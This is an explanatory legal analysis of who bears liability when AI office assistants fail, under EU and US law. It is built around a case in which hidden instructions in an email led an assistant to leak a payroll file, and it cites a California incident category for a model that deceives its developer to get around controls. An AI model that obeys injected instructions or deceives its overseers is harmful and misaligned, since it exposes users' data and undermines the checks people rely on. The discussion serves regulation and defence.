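Anyone who suffers damage can claim full compensation from any of the three companies that shares responsibility for it, and the company that pays can recover the others' shares. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the controller's instructions. In a November 2024 case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's personal data is itself damage. It suggested compensation of about €100 per person. At that rate the 400 employees could claim €40,000 in total, and a court might award more for sickness records.

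The distributor is liable to the tax firm for the developer's failures as if they were its own. This protection applies only if the developer is a subprocessor. The original terms for Claude Fable 5 in Copilot made Anthropic an independent processor, so a firm that lost data through Anthropic's fault would have had to pursue Anthropic directly.

### Three roles in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies the same companies differently. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The company that builds the assistant and sells it under its own name is the provider of an AI system. The tax firm is the deployer, because it uses the system for its work. The Act uses "distributor" to mean a reseller that passes on someone else's system. Microsoft is therefore the provider of Copilot, and Google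 is the provider of both the model and the system when Gemini summarises a message in Gmail.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) help companies decide whether a model is general-purpose. The threshold is 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in training, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Apple's model with three billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 5.6 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a recent model of that size.

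A model's developer must give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, including its permitted uses and technical instructions for integrating it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also signed a voluntary code of practice under which developers should answer further questions within 14 days. If a developer withholds this information, the distributor can complain to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

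In the Leipzig case, the distributor should therefore have known, at least in general terms, how well the model resists hidden instructions. It does not have to pass the developer's documentation on to the tax firm. The distributor also has no general duty under the Act to tell the developer about failures, although it is usually the first to hear of them.

Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test such a model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks, and protect the model against theft. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,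 and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the code of practice, the deadline for a first report ranges from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for breaches of fundamental rights laws.

It is debatable whether the Leipzig leak is a serious incident. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and a criminal has obtained the tax firm's data. But the duty to report belongs to a set of rules about large-scale harm, so a developer could reasonably conclude that one file does not qualify. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the same email had worked against 5,000 firms. The developer would first have to discover that, and under zero data retention it has no stored prompts to search.

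### What applies in December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act this summer, mainly to give companies more time. Cooley, a law firm, reports that the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27. Many duties for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have begun to apply six days later. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards before those duties applied. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against reading the delay as a general pause, and model developers' duties did continue.

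| AI Act duty | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Information for companies that build on a model | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | The distributor should have the developer's documentation |
| Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for models with systemic risk | Same dates | Applies if the developer's model is in this group |
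| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Applies since August 2026 | None |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Applies since December 2, 2026 | None |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions | Postponed to December 2, 2027 | None, unless the tax firm used the assistant for such a purpose |
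| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Postponed to August 2, 2028 | None |

AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, is the source for the date of the bans. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the law. Fines for model developers can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The postponement makes little difference to the Leipzig firm. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, but an assistant that summarises email is not normally high-risk. The distributor will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to report a leak like this one even after 2027. If the firm used the assistant to rank job applicants, it could take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, because a company that gives a system a new high-risk purpose can become its provider.

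The amendment also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office can supervise an assistant directly when one company provides both the assistant and the model, as Google does. When the companies are different, a national authority normally supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model. Both could therefore end up handling the leak in Leipzig, along with Saxony's data protection authority.

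### When changing a model makes a company its provider

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a distributor that retrains another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the retraining uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the developer used 3 × 10^25 operations, the distributor would have to use more than 10^25. Even then, the distributor's duties as a model provider cover only the modification.

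A distributor often does not know how much compute the developer used. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives substitute thresholds for such cases of one-third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for others. The original developer stays responsible for its own model unless it has explicitly excluded use in the EU, in which case the company that brings the model into the EU becomes its provider.

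Microsoft adds instructions and documents to the requests it sends to Claude. This involves no training, so it does not make Microsoft the provider of Claude.

The threshold spares smaller companies much paperwork. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". But compute is a poor measure of danger, because even a little further training can weaken a model's refusals. Slaughter and May, another law firm, describes the threshold as indicative. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission has some room to act against a dangerous change that takes little compute.

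Apple is probably the provider of the models in Siri AI, however much Google contributed to them, because the Act's definition includes a company that has a model developed for it and markets it under its own name. The one-third test would matter if regulators decided that Cloud Pro was a modified version of Gemini. Outsiders cannot apply the test because Apple has not published how much compute it used.

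### Product liability after December 9

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive expressly covers software, including software that runs in the cloud. Lawyers long disputed whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software at all.

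The distributor is liable as the manufacturer of the assistant. The developer is liable too if its model, as a component, made the assistant defective. A victim can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves.

Manufacturers could traditionally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they released the product. That defence no longer works for defects caused by updates the manufacturer controls or by its failure to supply a necessary security update. For example, a distributor that switches its assistant to a worse model in March cannot escape liability by showing that the assistant worked well in January.

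The directive also helps victims prove their claims. A court can order the company to disclose what it knows, including about a version it has since replaced. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one.

The Leipzig firm cannot claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals and does not cover data used for professional purposes. The 400 employees cannot claim for the leak itself, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data and its preamble rules out claims for a privacy violation alone. An employee who developed a medically recognised psychological illness because of the leak could claim. So could a home user whose assistant deleted the only copies of her family photos, if she suffered a financial loss.

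It is also unclear how the date applies to assistants already in use. A substantial change to a product can count as placing it on the market again, but generally only if the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee the change. Microsoft built Copilot so that its models can be replaced, so a court might decide that an ordinary change of model does not make Copilot a new product. EU countries apply the directive through their own statutes, and their courts may at first disagree with each other on this question.

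The Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with repairs. Since September 11, 2026, makers of software products have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. From December 2027, they must also fix flaws without delay throughout a support period. The Act covers installed programs and the maker's servers they need, but generally not services people use only through a website. The distributor's duty to report the Leipzig leak may therefore depend on whether the employee opened the assistant in a desktop program or a browser.

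### California and New York

The main American laws on advanced AI apply to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the full set of duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model.

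SB 53 does not bind a company merely because it distributes another company's model. Microsoft and Apple far exceed the law's revenue threshold, so it covers them if they have trained a model above the compute threshold. Apple does not appear to have published the kind of framework the law requires, which may mean it considers its models below that threshold.

The developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

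- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

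A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. None of the failures of default AI features described so far, including the leak of one payroll file, would come close to that threshold. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but victims cannot sue under these provisions.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The deadline for reporting incidents remained 72 hours, much shorter than California's,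 according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, according to IRMI, an insurance education company. An IT administrator who saw a model do something truly dangerous could therefore report it directly, without relying on the distributor to inform the developer. Victims cannot sue under this law either. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written before the amendments, notes that the law does not regulate companies that only deploy AI.

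The federal government would prefer a single set of rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order opposing state AI laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime." But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York has left room for compromise by letting its new office accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

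### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Elon Musk for SpaceX and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its four parts: companies should set up internal controls on their models, have a dedicated team run the controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

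The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the Accord's text suggests lawmakers might later turn its steps into law.

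*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to the text. Apple has not signed either, so Google is the only signatory among the three companies whose default features are at issue here.

The Accord originally had no timetable. On December 3 the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The government's AI task force must also report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*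 (2026), so its report would be due around the end of January.

One planned control relevant to office assistants is the companies' promise to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor at Anthropic could check whether Claude tends to access systems in such ways. But the Accord would not cover a fault in the permissions or link filters that Microsoft had built around Claude, because Microsoft has promised nothing. Apple controls how Siri AI can act inside other apps, so the same applies there.

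### How indemnities move the cost

Companies can use contracts to change who ultimately pays for a failure. One way is an indemnity, in which one company promises to cover another's losses from a particular kind of event. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment is an example, but it covers copyright claims and would not help the Leipzig firm.

For other losses, cloud contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability, often to the previous 12 months' fees. If the firm's 40 licences cost €30 a month each, the limit would be €14,400. A firm that had paid the 400 employees €40,000 would bear the remaining €25,600 itself, even if the distributor and the developer were entirely at fault. German courts are fairly strict about such limits in standard terms, including between businesses, so the firm might recover more if it sued.

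The employees never agreed to the contract, so they can still claim the full amount from any company responsible under the GDPR. The contract also does not change the companies' legal duties. Even if the distributor promised to cover the whole loss, the tax firm would still have to notify the regulator within 72 hours.

An indemnity can weaken the incentive to prevent failures if it protects the company best placed to prevent them. If the distributor agreed to cover all losses from injected instructions, the developer would save little money by making its model more resistant to them. A well-designed indemnity can strengthen the incentive, as the safeguards condition in Microsoft's copyright promise does by giving customers a financial reason to leave those safeguards on.

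### Where responsibility should lie

The best argument for regulating developers is that only they can correct a model's faults in every product that uses it. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so regulators can supervise them closely. California and New York take this approach. It suits dangers that come from the model's abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because these are much the same in any product.

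It suits the Leipzig leak less well, because the distributor, not the developer, decided that the assistant could search payroll files and would be on by default. The distributor can also reverse those decisions.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. For leaks, that will often be the distributor, because a distributor can close one channel to the outside more easily than a developer can train a model never to follow a hidden instruction, which no developer has yet managed.

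Making distributors solely responsible would have drawbacks too. Microsoft can test a model on a large scale, but a start-up with ten employees that builds a scheduling assistant on the same model cannot. The start-up would have to accept a risk it could not measure, buy insurance or leave the market to larger rivals. Developers would also have less reason to fix weaknesses in their models if only distributors were responsible for the resulting harm.

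Joint responsibility is best for victims. The employees in Leipzig do not have to find out whether the filter or the model failed, and they are still compensated if one of the companies goes bankrupt. The GDPR and the new liability rules both impose joint responsibility. The main objection is that each company may leave prevention to the other.

The strength of that objection depends on how the companies divide the losses afterwards. Suppose a better filter would cost the distributor €600,000 a year and prevent €1 million in losses. If the two companies always split losses equally, the filter saves the distributor only €500,000, so the distributor has no financial reason to build it. If each pays according to its share of the fault, a distributor that skipped the filter might have to bear most of the €1 million, which would make the filter worth building.

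Dividing damages by fault requires evidence of what each company did. The distributor's logs may show which passages the assistant retrieved and which links it let through, while the developer's tests show how often the model obeys hidden instructions. The AI Act requires the developer to give information to the distributor, but not the reverse, so the developer would need its contract with the distributor or a court order to get the logs.
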